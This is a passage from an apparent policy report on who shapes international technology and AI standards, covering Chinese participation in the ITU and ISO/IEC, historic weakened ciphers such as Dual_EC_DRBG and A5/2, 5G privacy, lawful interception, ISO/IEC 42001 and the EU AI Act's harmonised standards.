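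Even inside China, publishing a standard does not ensure that organisations use it. Li Aixian reported that, more than five years after an important food-safety standard became mandatory, only 55.5 per cent of the organisations concerned knew about it. A voluntary AI standard in a foreign country is unlikely to do better unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

### New IP

The Internet Protocol, or IP, is the common format in which networks pass data to one another. In September 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to begin work on a replacement called New IP. China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry co-sponsored the proposal, according to ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators. Huawei argued that future services such as holograms and remote surgery would need a new design. Under the proposal, networks could use addresses of different lengths and types, and applications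 would get guarantees about how quickly their data arrived.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open development of the internet, collected the objections. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, warned that networks without a common address system would need complex translation between them, making connections slower and more fragile. European operators feared having to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. Some of the promised services were physically impossible on a global scale, because light travels only about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no protocol can deliver data across an ocean in that time.

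*Internet Evolution Approaches* (Badran, 2022) records that in July 2020 Huawei renamed the project "Future Vertical Communications Networks" but left its proposed study questions unchanged. That December the two ITU study groups concerned refused to take on the work and halted discussion of it until at least March 2022.

Huawei's New IP proposal failed even though Chinese organisations had been sending the ITU more submissions than organisations from any other country. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, headed the ITU at the time, and an employee of Huawei's American subsidiary had chaired the group that studied future networks. Exovera concludes that the United States and its partners can stop a Chinese proposal when they make the effort. But the opposition was not only American, and it had strong technical arguments. Opponents also stopped New IP before it became a formal work item, and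 the ITU rejects almost nothing after that stage.

Parts of the plan soon came back as smaller proposals. In March 2021 the ITU received proposals on "polymorphic networking" and "immersive real-time communications", and in September one on security for networks with guaranteed delivery times. Opponents may find it harder to organise against several small proposals than one large one. Still, ITU approval would not have put New IP into use. The Internet Society points out that operators leave many existing features switched off because they see no business case for them.

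### Facial recognition

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* names ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom. Human rights campaigners said the drafts read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) says the drafts suggested uses for the technology, such as policing, monitoring employees and finding particular people in crowds.

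Much of the concern came from the belief that developing countries turn ITU standards into policy. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, as saying that African states "tend to go along with" China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. The claim is plausible, because some governments do base policy on ITU standards.

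But Biometric Update's example is Uganda's purchase of Huawei cameras with facial recognition, made while the ITU standards were still proposals, so the standards cannot have caused the sale. If anything, the example suggests that sales came first and that an ITU standard could later help to justify them. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) raised this possibility, predicting that China would present the standards as a UN seal of approval for its products.

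A proper test would be to search for laws, regulations and public tenders that cite the ITU's facial recognition standards or copy their wording, and compare countries that had already bought Chinese systems with those that had not. Wingfield's remark is an informed judgement about how governments behave. Until someone counts such laws, regulations and tenders, it is safer to say that ITU standards could spread facial recognition policies than that they have.

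### State direction or ordinary catching up

The Chinese state appears to direct much of this activity. It sets priorities, pays for participation and counts the results, and its industry ministry put its name to New IP. Exovera found that an evaluation centre overseen by the Ministry of State Security helped lead work on ISO and IEC standards for quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that China should help write the "competition rules" of the new industrial economy.

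The United States Studies Centre favours the other reading, that China is mostly catching up. China has become one of the world's largest economies and its largest manufacturer, but it still holds fewer posts than its research output would predict, while European countries hold more. The Centre acknowledges that Chinese subsidies may have inflated the patent and paper counts used to measure that output, in which case China may not be underrepresented. But Exovera, whose American defence links give it little reason to play down a Chinese threat, reports that most industry experts think ISO and IEC have strong enough rules to stop one country from dominating them.

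Catching up is the better explanation for ISO and IEC, where China's rise has been steady and other countries still hold most posts. It explains the ITU less well. China's annual submissions there more than doubled between 2012 and 2021, from 448 to 1,055, as one would expect from a government that rewards quantity. But China's share is also high partly because American organisations prefer to work in other bodies and sent the ITU only about 150 to 250 submissions a year.

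In a strategy published in 2018, India's government also made leadership in international standards an official goal, and in 2022 India ranked third in the world for scientific and engineering papers. Yet in 2024 it held only 24 leadership posts at ISO and no IEC secretariats, so ambition and research output were not enough to secure a leading role. China also had large manufacturers with products to standardise and a government that paid them to take part, but the comparison does not show which of these mattered more.

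## Security and surveillance choices in earlier standards

Western governments were using standards to influence the security of technologies long before China had much say in the committees. They got deliberately weak encryption into mobile networks and a random number generator that probably had a hidden key into an ISO standard. Companies used both for years, until outsiders exposed the weaknesses and the industry removed them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost a later contest at ISO because of the exposure. Other security features were optional in the standards, so network operators and the governments that regulate them decided whether to use them.

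### Weak encryption for export

GSM encrypts calls on the radio link between a phone and the network to stop anyone with a receiver from listening in. Four engineers who worked on it in the late 1980s told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* that they had wanted 128-bit keys, according to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). Negotiators from Britain, and possibly from other countries, resisted. One engineer remembered a request for 48 bits, and said that West Germany had wanted stronger encryption because it feared East German spying. The negotiators settled on an effective length of 54 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so 54 bits gave 64 times as many keys as 48, but far fewer than 128. Another engineer, Thomas Haug, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily.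 The engineers were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, and Haug's account is second-hand.

The reason for the next compromise is better documented. GSM had two main ciphers (methods of encryption), A5/1 and A5/2, and its designers made A5/2 weaker. *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, attributes A5/2 to COCOM, the West's Cold War export control system. Suppliers were to sell A5/2 equipment to the Eastern bloc and A5/1 equipment in western Europe, according to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010). But GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) reported that most of the world's GSM operators were using A5/2, for export-control reasons, more than a decade after the Cold War ended.

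The designers had kept A5/2 secret, but outsiders reconstructed it in the late 1990s. In August 2003 the Israeli cryptographers Barkan, Biham and Keller published an attack that could find the key in under a second on a personal computer, using only a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. Calls on A5/1 networks were also vulnerable, because a phone derived the same key for either cipher. An eavesdropper could record a call encrypted with A5/1, later pose as the network, and get the phone to derive the same key again but encrypt with A5/2. Breaking A5/2 then revealed the key to the recorded call.

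GSMA obtained permission to export A5/1 more widely and proposed removing A5/2 from phones by the end of 2005, but the work took until July 2007. *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a timeline compiled by the open-source mobile software project Osmocom, shows that the operators reluctant to drop A5/2 in 2006 were mainly North American, although they should always have been able to get A5/1. By then GSMA was telling operators that A5/2 protected calls no better than having no encryption. A stronger cipher, A5/3, had been available since 2002, but in 2007 almost no network equipment supported it.

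GSM's early mobile data service had a similar flaw. Its GEA-1 cipher used a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* describes an attack that takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, some 17 million times fewer than trying every key. The paper concludes that the flaw was very unlikely to be an accident. ETSI, which designed the cipher, confirmed that it had followed export rules limiting the cipher's strength, according to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*.

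Export controls let governments weaken these standards without having to win a vote in the standards bodies. A supplier that could not get a licence for equipment with strong encryption could not sell it abroad, however good the specification was. The industry also needed the same governments' permission before it could replace A5/2 with A5/1.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. They usually use an algorithm to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. Anyone who learns the algorithm's internal state can predict the rest of the stream. The NSA supplied one such algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, and *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how its back door works.

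The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which one can multiply a point by a whole number. The multiplication is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. If *s* is the secret state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, the generator at each step produces

output: *r* = x(*sQ*)

next state: *s*′ = x(*sP*)

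Suppose whoever chose the points made *P* = *dQ* and kept the number *d*. From the output *r*, that person can recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the result gives the next state, which determines every later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but that person can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dual_EC_DRBG reached ISO through an unusual American intervention. In 2003 the joint ISO and IEC committee for IT security had a nearly complete standard for random number generators that did not include the algorithm, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included the algorithm and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. The case fits ITIF's view that power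 belongs to whoever brings a well-made draft, although this draft came late. None of the published documents named the algorithm's author, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, from the same researchers' website, finds it unclear whether the ISO committee knew where the algorithm had come from.

People inside the process noticed the problem early. In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the two authors listed on the NIST standard, asked where *Q* came from. A colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had forbidden him to publicly discuss another way of generating it. NIST then added instructions for choosing other points, but products had to use the original ones to get government certification. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists what went wrong: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and the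 editors ignored or played down outside criticism. The standard included a method for choosing points that would prove nobody held a hidden key, but apparently no one ever used it.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door. Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered the algorithm, and RSA Security made it the default in its BSAFE library. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it after the disclosure, especially as it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included making the algorithm the BSAFE default. In the government-certified version of OpenSSL, the algorithm failed its self-test, so probably nobody ever used it there.

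Bernstein and colleagues tested the danger by replacing the points in several libraries with points whose *d* they knew. A small computing cluster could then recover the state from a secure web connection in at most two or three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another.

The algorithm lost its official standing only after September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST told users to stop using it, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced its removal from NIST's standard. ISO and IEC published *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011*, by their joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1.

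A former technical director at the NSA said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, but that does not explain the payment to RSA. Nobody outside the agency has produced *d*, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is circumstantial, though strong. Other people could also exploit the design. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had used the algorithm in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2015 it discovered that intruders had changed the code, and researchers then found that the intruders had substituted a different *Q* in 2012.

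### ISO refuses Simon and Speck

In 2013, just as the Snowden disclosures began, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for sensors and other devices with little computing power. The NSA wanted them included in the ISO and IEC standard for lightweight ciphers, which meant persuading the committee that had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG a decade earlier.

This time the delegates resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected the NSA of promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. One Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said openly that he did not trust the designers. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee abandoned the whole proposal in April 2018.

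Cryptographers had broken only shortened versions of Simon and Speck, so the committee may have turned down two sound ciphers. But its members could not find out what the NSA knew, and critics complained that the agency had explained too little of the design. After Dual_EC_DRBG, it was reasonable to ask for more explanation. Three years before the vote, Kelsey had named Simon and Speck as examples of algorithms that the NSA should bring to conferences and standards organisations for open review. The NSA had done so, but the committee still rejected both ciphers.

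Despite the refusal, a different joint committee of ISO and IEC, which deals with automatic identification, published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags later in 2018. A proposal that one group of experts rejects can still win approval from another, even within the same organisation. Outside radio tags, though, the distrust persisted. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, but dropped it that summer in favour of its own design.

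### The unexplained seeds

The disclosures also revived doubts about older standards. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which now helps to secure much of the web. The method generates each curve by running an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. This makes it hard to pick a seed that produces a particular curve, but someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a billion could try billions of seeds and publish one that produced a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds and did not say where they came from.

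The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise to make the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, then forgot the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that its Claude model had instead traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure. The seed for P-256, for example, comes from a run that started on 16 August 1997.

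The finding limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could have picked any of them as a starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it would have had

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰ choices.

In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a way to plant a weak curve that used 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out this method. He could not explain why the NSA skipped about half of the valid seeds, but the allowance of 16 is large enough to cover it.

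Most specialists already trusted the curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. The suspicion lasted anyway, mostly among non-specialists, and Valsorda thinks it damaged confidence in sound systems. The NSA could have avoided this by publishing a few timestamps in 2000. The explanation came just as the industry prepared to replace elliptic curves with methods that can resist quantum computers.

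### Hiding a phone's identity in 5G

Each mobile subscriber has a permanent identity number. In earlier generations, a phone would send it unencrypted when a network requested it, so police, spies and criminals could use fake base stations to find out whose phones were nearby. For 5G, 3GPP adopted a remedy that researchers and equipment makers such as Ericsson had worked on. The phone encrypts the part of the number that identifies the subscriber with the home operator's public key, so that the result looks different each time and only the home operator can decrypt it.

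3GPP specified two ways to encrypt the number, one of which uses P-256. It also specified a "null scheme", in which the phone sends the number unencrypted. GSMA lists both encryption schemes as mandatory to support in phones and in the network function that decrypts the number, and the null scheme as "not recommended". But a phone uses the null scheme if its operator has chosen it or has not supplied a key. The operator therefore decides whether customers get the protection that manufacturers have to build.

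Operators have little incentive to use 5G's protection for subscriber identifiers, because they must pay to put keys on SIM cards and few customers could tell whether they had. The protection also requires a 5G core network, and many operators began by connecting 5G radio equipment to their 4G core, where a phone can still reveal its identifier. Even on a full 5G network, an attacker may be able to force a phone back to an older generation.

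Encrypting calls and data is optional for 5G networks too. GSMA recommends that operators prohibit unencrypted connections, except for some emergency calls and in countries whose law bans encryption. For many of these features, suppliers' default settings matter more than GSMA's recommendations because, as GSMA admits, most operators may not know of the recommendations and are likely to keep the defaults.

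China used the same flexibility to add a cipher of its own. At the request of Chinese operators, 3GPP included ZUC in 4G and later in 5G. GSMA considers ZUC strong, but support is optional for phones and networks, so foreign manufacturers can leave it out unless a customer or regulator requires it. Asking for less helped China succeed with ZUC after its Wi-Fi security protocol, WAPI, was rejected.

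### Who would standardise wiretapping

Lawful interception means tapping communications under legal authority, such as a court order. A 1994 US law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable, and as calls began moving to the internet, IETF participants debated whether its protocols should support wiretapping. In May 2000, the IETF issued a policy statement declining to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It argued that national laws differ too much for an international body to design around them, and that the added complexity would make protocols less secure. It took no moral position on wiretapping, and encouraged people who designed tapping methods to publish them for review.

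ETSI and 3GPP took the opposite course and wrote standards for how an operator receives an order, copies the target's calls and data, and delivers them to the authorities, along with details such as who called whom and when. National law decides whom the authorities may tap and who must approve it. Unlike the ITU's drafts on facial recognition, these standards had legal requirements behind them from the start, so operators had to buy equipment capable of interception. A common format also let suppliers sell much the same system in many countries.

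Internet wiretapping went ahead despite the IETF's refusal. The router maker Cisco published its own interception design in 2004, and a year later American regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband providers. But the IETF's decisions affected what a tap can collect. Its protocols now encrypt most web traffic between the user's device and the website, so an internet provider can often hand over little more than which sites a customer visited.

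Another dispute arose over TLS 1.3, the IETF's current protocol for securing web connections. Banks and other companies wanted an option that would let them decrypt traffic inside their own data centres. The IETF did not agree to it, and in 2018 ETSI published a variant that allowed this. ETSI renamed the variant after the IETF objected to its use of the TLS name. A server can use ETSI's variant with an ordinary browser, so the IETF could not stop companies from using the option by leaving it out of its own standard.

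Interception systems also attract people who have no legal authority to use them. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the system for ordering lawful taps, but the underlying functions were already in its Ericsson switches. In November 2024 American officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. ETSI and 3GPP do not inspect how operators protect such systems, so that is left to the operators and their national regulators.

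## How international AI standards are written and gain legal force

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence, is the main source of formal international AI standards. Companies can be certified under its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage their AI work, but the standard does not limit what their models may do. SC 42's texts gain legal force only when someone else gives it to them. The European Union has gone furthest in tying AI standards to law, but it asked a separate European committee to write the standards it needed.

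### Who runs SC 42

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017 and gave its secretariat to ANSI, the American national member. SC 42 has had only one chair, the American engineer Wael William Diab, whose term ISO lists as running through the end of 2027. Diab was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post, so an observer could have cited his appointment as evidence of either American or Chinese influence. ANSI also administers the parent committee, JTC 1, which covers all of information technology. Laura Lindsay, an ANSI nominee, will chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to ISO's *TMB Resolutions 2026* (2026).

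China hosted SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. China's official account of the meeting suggests that the authorities saw standards as a way to lead international governance of AI safety and ethics, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018).

Experts draft the standards in five working groups and in joint groups with other committees, such as those for health and finance. In September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Organisations such as the European Commission, the WTO and Consumers International can follow the work as liaisons but cannot vote.

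New projects need two-thirds approval. If all 49 countries voted, 33 would have to approve a project, so any 17 could block it. Holding the chair and the secretariat does not give the United States a veto. In October 2024 SC 42 launched one ballot over the objections of Australia, Britain and the United States, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records.

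### China's share of the seats

A Chinese official told the People's Daily Overseas Edition in December 2026 that China had 155 expert registrations in SC 42 and two of its working-group convenors, 40 per cent of all convenors. A convenor leads a group's meetings and steers its drafts. The percentage is right for the five working groups, but it leaves out the six joint groups.

| Group | Subject | Convenor's country |
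|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | China (previously the United States) |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing | Britain |
| JWG 3 | Health | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | France |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Switzerland |
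| JWG 7 | Finance | Ireland |

The table follows SC 42's September 2025 list of convenors, except for WG 2. The list names an American for that group, but a Chinese expert had taken over by December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). For joint groups, the table gives only SC 42's convenor, because the partner committee often appoints a second one.

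Ireland also led two of the five working groups, but people do not generally take this as evidence that it controls AI standards. Across all 11 groups, China and Japan each had two convenors (18 per cent each), and European countries had seven (64 per cent). The United States had none, though it kept the chair and the secretariat.

The 155 registrations are harder to compare. The Chinese term refers to registrations rather than people, so an expert who joined three groups would be counted three times. SESEC put the number of Chinese experts at over 100 in December 2025, or roughly one in eight of SC 42's total. SC 42 gives no matching figures for the United States and Europe. Registered experts may also do very little. The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* from BIS, India's national standards body, has the note "No further response" beside the names of several people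 who had said they would contribute.

The share of projects that China leads is a better measure. SESEC lists six published SC 42 documents led by Chinese experts and five in preparation. A few months earlier, SC 42 had counted 40 published documents and 61 active projects, so China led about 15 per cent of the published documents and 8 per cent of the active projects. Since SESEC's list totals only 11, most of the 78 international AI standards that China says it leads must belong to other committees.

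China has built a large domestic organisation to support this work. Its national counterpart to SC 42 had 602 member enterprises in mid-2025 and was recruiting experts for the international committee, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). Büthe and Mattli's theory would predict that such a system helps.

Zhu, in a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes China's approach as led by enterprises and guided by the state. Companies and research institutes draft the national AI standards, and the government sets the priorities and publishes the results. Zhu also expected ISO and IEC to lose importance as the United States and China dealt with each other directly. So far governments have not acted as if they agree. The number of countries in SC 42 grew by about 15 per cent in the year to September 2025.

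### What the documents ask for

Some SC 42 publications contain no requirements. ISO and IEC drafters use "shall" for what a user must do to claim conformity and "should" for a recommendation. A technical report contains only information. A technical specification covers a subject that is still developing or on which the committee could not yet agree on a full standard.

SC 42 published four full standards, two technical specifications and two technical reports in the year to September 2025. Even a full standard may contain mainly guidance. ISO/IEC 42005, for example, mainly gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, but they apply to the auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

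Of the six published documents that China led, only two are full standards. The document closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, and how to check that the handover works. It gives engineers a common way to describe control but doesn't set a minimum that every AI product must meet.

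### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and an auditor checks compliance with the other seven.

| Clause | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
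|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role in AI and the people and issues that matter | Which products and departments to include |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of what the policy says |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | How much risk to accept |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How much to spend |
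| 8. Operation | Carry out its plans and repeat the assessments | Which models to build and release |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system | Which corrections to make |

Clause 6 is the most important for safety. The company first sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also assess what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society.

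The company chooses its controls by consulting Annex A, which lists 38. They include testing a system before deployment, keeping logs, checking data quality, and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company may leave out a control if it records a reason. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no list of forbidden capabilities, no test that a model must pass and no level of risk at which development must stop. An auditor certifying a company to the standard checks whether it followed its procedure, not whether its decisions were right. Suppose two developers discover that their new models can write working attacks on common software. Both could keep their certificates if one withholds its model and the other releases its model after adding a usage policy and some monitoring and recording that management accepts the remaining risk.

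The certificate still has some value. To get it, a company must write down who is responsible and what they decided, and an auditor can catch managers who ignore their own policy. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, and several large cloud companies have it for some of their services. But customers need to check its scope, because a company can have one product certified and leave out its research on more capable models.

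### Generative AI and the most capable models

The Chinese-led project on generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, is a technical specification with "guidance on addressing risks" in its title. Both features limit its force. Guidance consists of recommendations, so a developer that ignored it would not violate any requirement, even one in the document.

China does not plan to adopt this text unchanged. At a December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, were also contributing to the international project. They intended to borrow the international framework but said its technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes would be too large for the national standard to count even as a modified adoption of the international one. Many of the experts wanted to publish the national standard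 before the international one, to gain an early advantage in shaping the domestic industry.

Chinese law is one likely reason for the difference. Zhu describes a Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services whose first category of risk is violating "core socialist values". The drafters, from a different national committee, took the categories directly from government regulations. An international committee that works by consensus would be unlikely to accept that category, so Chinese experts can win agreement on a general method for managing risk but have to decide domestically what counts as a risk. Leading the project may give them prestige and early knowledge of the text, but it has not let them export the part of China's rules that most worries Western governments.

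Chinese experts have also proposed a security standard for services that run large models for customers. It would help protect services already in use from threats such as prompt injection (where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads) and data leaks between customers.

SC 42 has done little on the risks specific to the most capable models. Its 2025 plan lists new projects on reporting AI incidents, testing, and teamwork between people and machines, but none that would limit dangerous capabilities. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, only once, as a "potential AGI related topic" that WG 5 might take up in five years or more. A Chinese expert convenes that group, so China could be well placed if the work begins. In the summer of 2026, the committee was still amending its basic vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC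 22989, to cover generative AI and AI agents, according to *USNC Current* (2026), a publication of the U.S. National Committee of the IEC.

### What the WTO rule requires

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, including those that are nearly finished. Governments may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include national security and the protection of human health and safety. Following the international standard also gives a government some protection, because its regulation is then presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless another country shows otherwise.

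Peru used this rule to win a dispute with the European Union over the name "sardines", which EU law reserved for one species. A voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one that Peru exported, if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favour, and the EU had to change its law. The judges also held that an international standard could count under the rule even if the body that wrote it had not adopted it by consensus.

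A similar case about AI would be harder to win. The agreement covers goods, and a company that offers a model over the internet from a foreign data centre is probably selling a service. The WTO's agreement on services gives international standards much less weight. A government could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is ineffective for keeping dangerous systems off the market because it doesn't define "dangerous". Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing.

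The rule could still make a weak standard harmful. If SC 42 published a product standard with low safety requirements, a country whose companies met it could challenge stricter laws elsewhere as barriers to trade. The stricter government would have a good defence, because the agreement lets each country choose its own level of protection. But defending the law would take time and money, and a smaller country might prefer to copy the standard.

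### National adoption, purchasing and contracts

A national standards body can reissue an international standard under its own number, with or without changes. This makes the text easier to find and cite but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Countries can also borrow ideas from a standard without adopting its text. China's 2025 standard on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk drew on ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guide to risk management, but added its own grading system. SESEC describes the Chinese standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of ISO/IEC 23894.

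Legislators can go further by naming a standard. Colorado's AI law of 2024 required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to have a reasonable programme for managing risk. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework as guides to what counted as reasonable. The standard would have affected companies' legal position without becoming mandatory. However, the state's legislature postponed the law before it took effect, and standards committees had no power to prevent this.

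Governments can also use standards when they buy AI systems. The WTO's procurement agreement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it, requires public buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. Private customers can also require compliance with a standard in their contracts. If a hospital requires its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the supplier loses it, the hospital may be able to end the contract even if no law mentions the standard. Losing a contract is the kind of penalty that the safety game needs, but it depends on the buyer caring enough to include the clause.

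### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. The Act does not define these duties in technical detail, so the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write harmonised standards that do.

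JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text, and national members comment and vote on it. The European Commission then checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A developer may still use another method, but has to show that it meets those requirements.

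A company that sells a remote biometric identification system can assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards; otherwise, it must pay an independent body to assess it. The EU's highest court has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

JTC 21 could have saved time by reusing SC 42's work, and European and international standards bodies have agreements that allow this. It has adopted some of SC 42's standards, including the one on vocabulary, but the international standards were often unsuitable for the AI Act's central legal duties. ISO's risk management approach defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk very well under ISO's definition by protecting its own profits. JTC 21 therefore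 began writing its own standards on risk management and on the quality management system that the Act requires, although ISO/IEC 42001 already covered much of the same material.

This limits what a country can achieve through SC 42, because winning an argument there does not settle what companies must do in Europe, the largest market with a detailed AI law. Foreign companies can take part in JTC 21 through their European subsidiaries, but only European national bodies can vote.

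The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard that passed its public enquiry to skip the usual final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The draft on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, at the end of October 2025.

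In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the standards were missing. The European Parliament and national governments agreed on new dates in 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

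At the start of December 2026, the first of these duties was still a year away. The Commission has to assess and cite the standards before then for companies to benefit from them. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice instead.

The late standards postponed the date the law applies, which is a larger effect than most clauses in a finished standard could have. A company that wanted to delay regulation would therefore have a reason to prolong the committee's debates. There is a more innocent explanation for the delay in JTC 21, whose members had to turn duties about fundamental rights into technical requirements with few earlier standards to copy. Many companies and several governments also wanted the postponement for other reasons. The new dates are fixed and no longer depend on the standards, so there is now less to gain from slowing the work.

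### The data quality standard that China led

The best example of Chinese influence on European AI rules is ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on managing the quality of data for machine learning. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal in April 2020 and approved the project that October (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and ISO and IEC published the standard in 2024. Chinese experts led the project within WG 2, although both convenors that JTC 1 lists for the group up to November 2024 were American. This supports ITIF's argument that drafting matters more than chairing.

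The standard describes a process for planning, collecting, preparing, labelling and checking data, and gives advice on organising the people who label training examples. Much of this is sensible practice that Chinese, American and European developers could equally follow. The standard does not set an acceptable error rate or decide which groups of people a dataset must represent.

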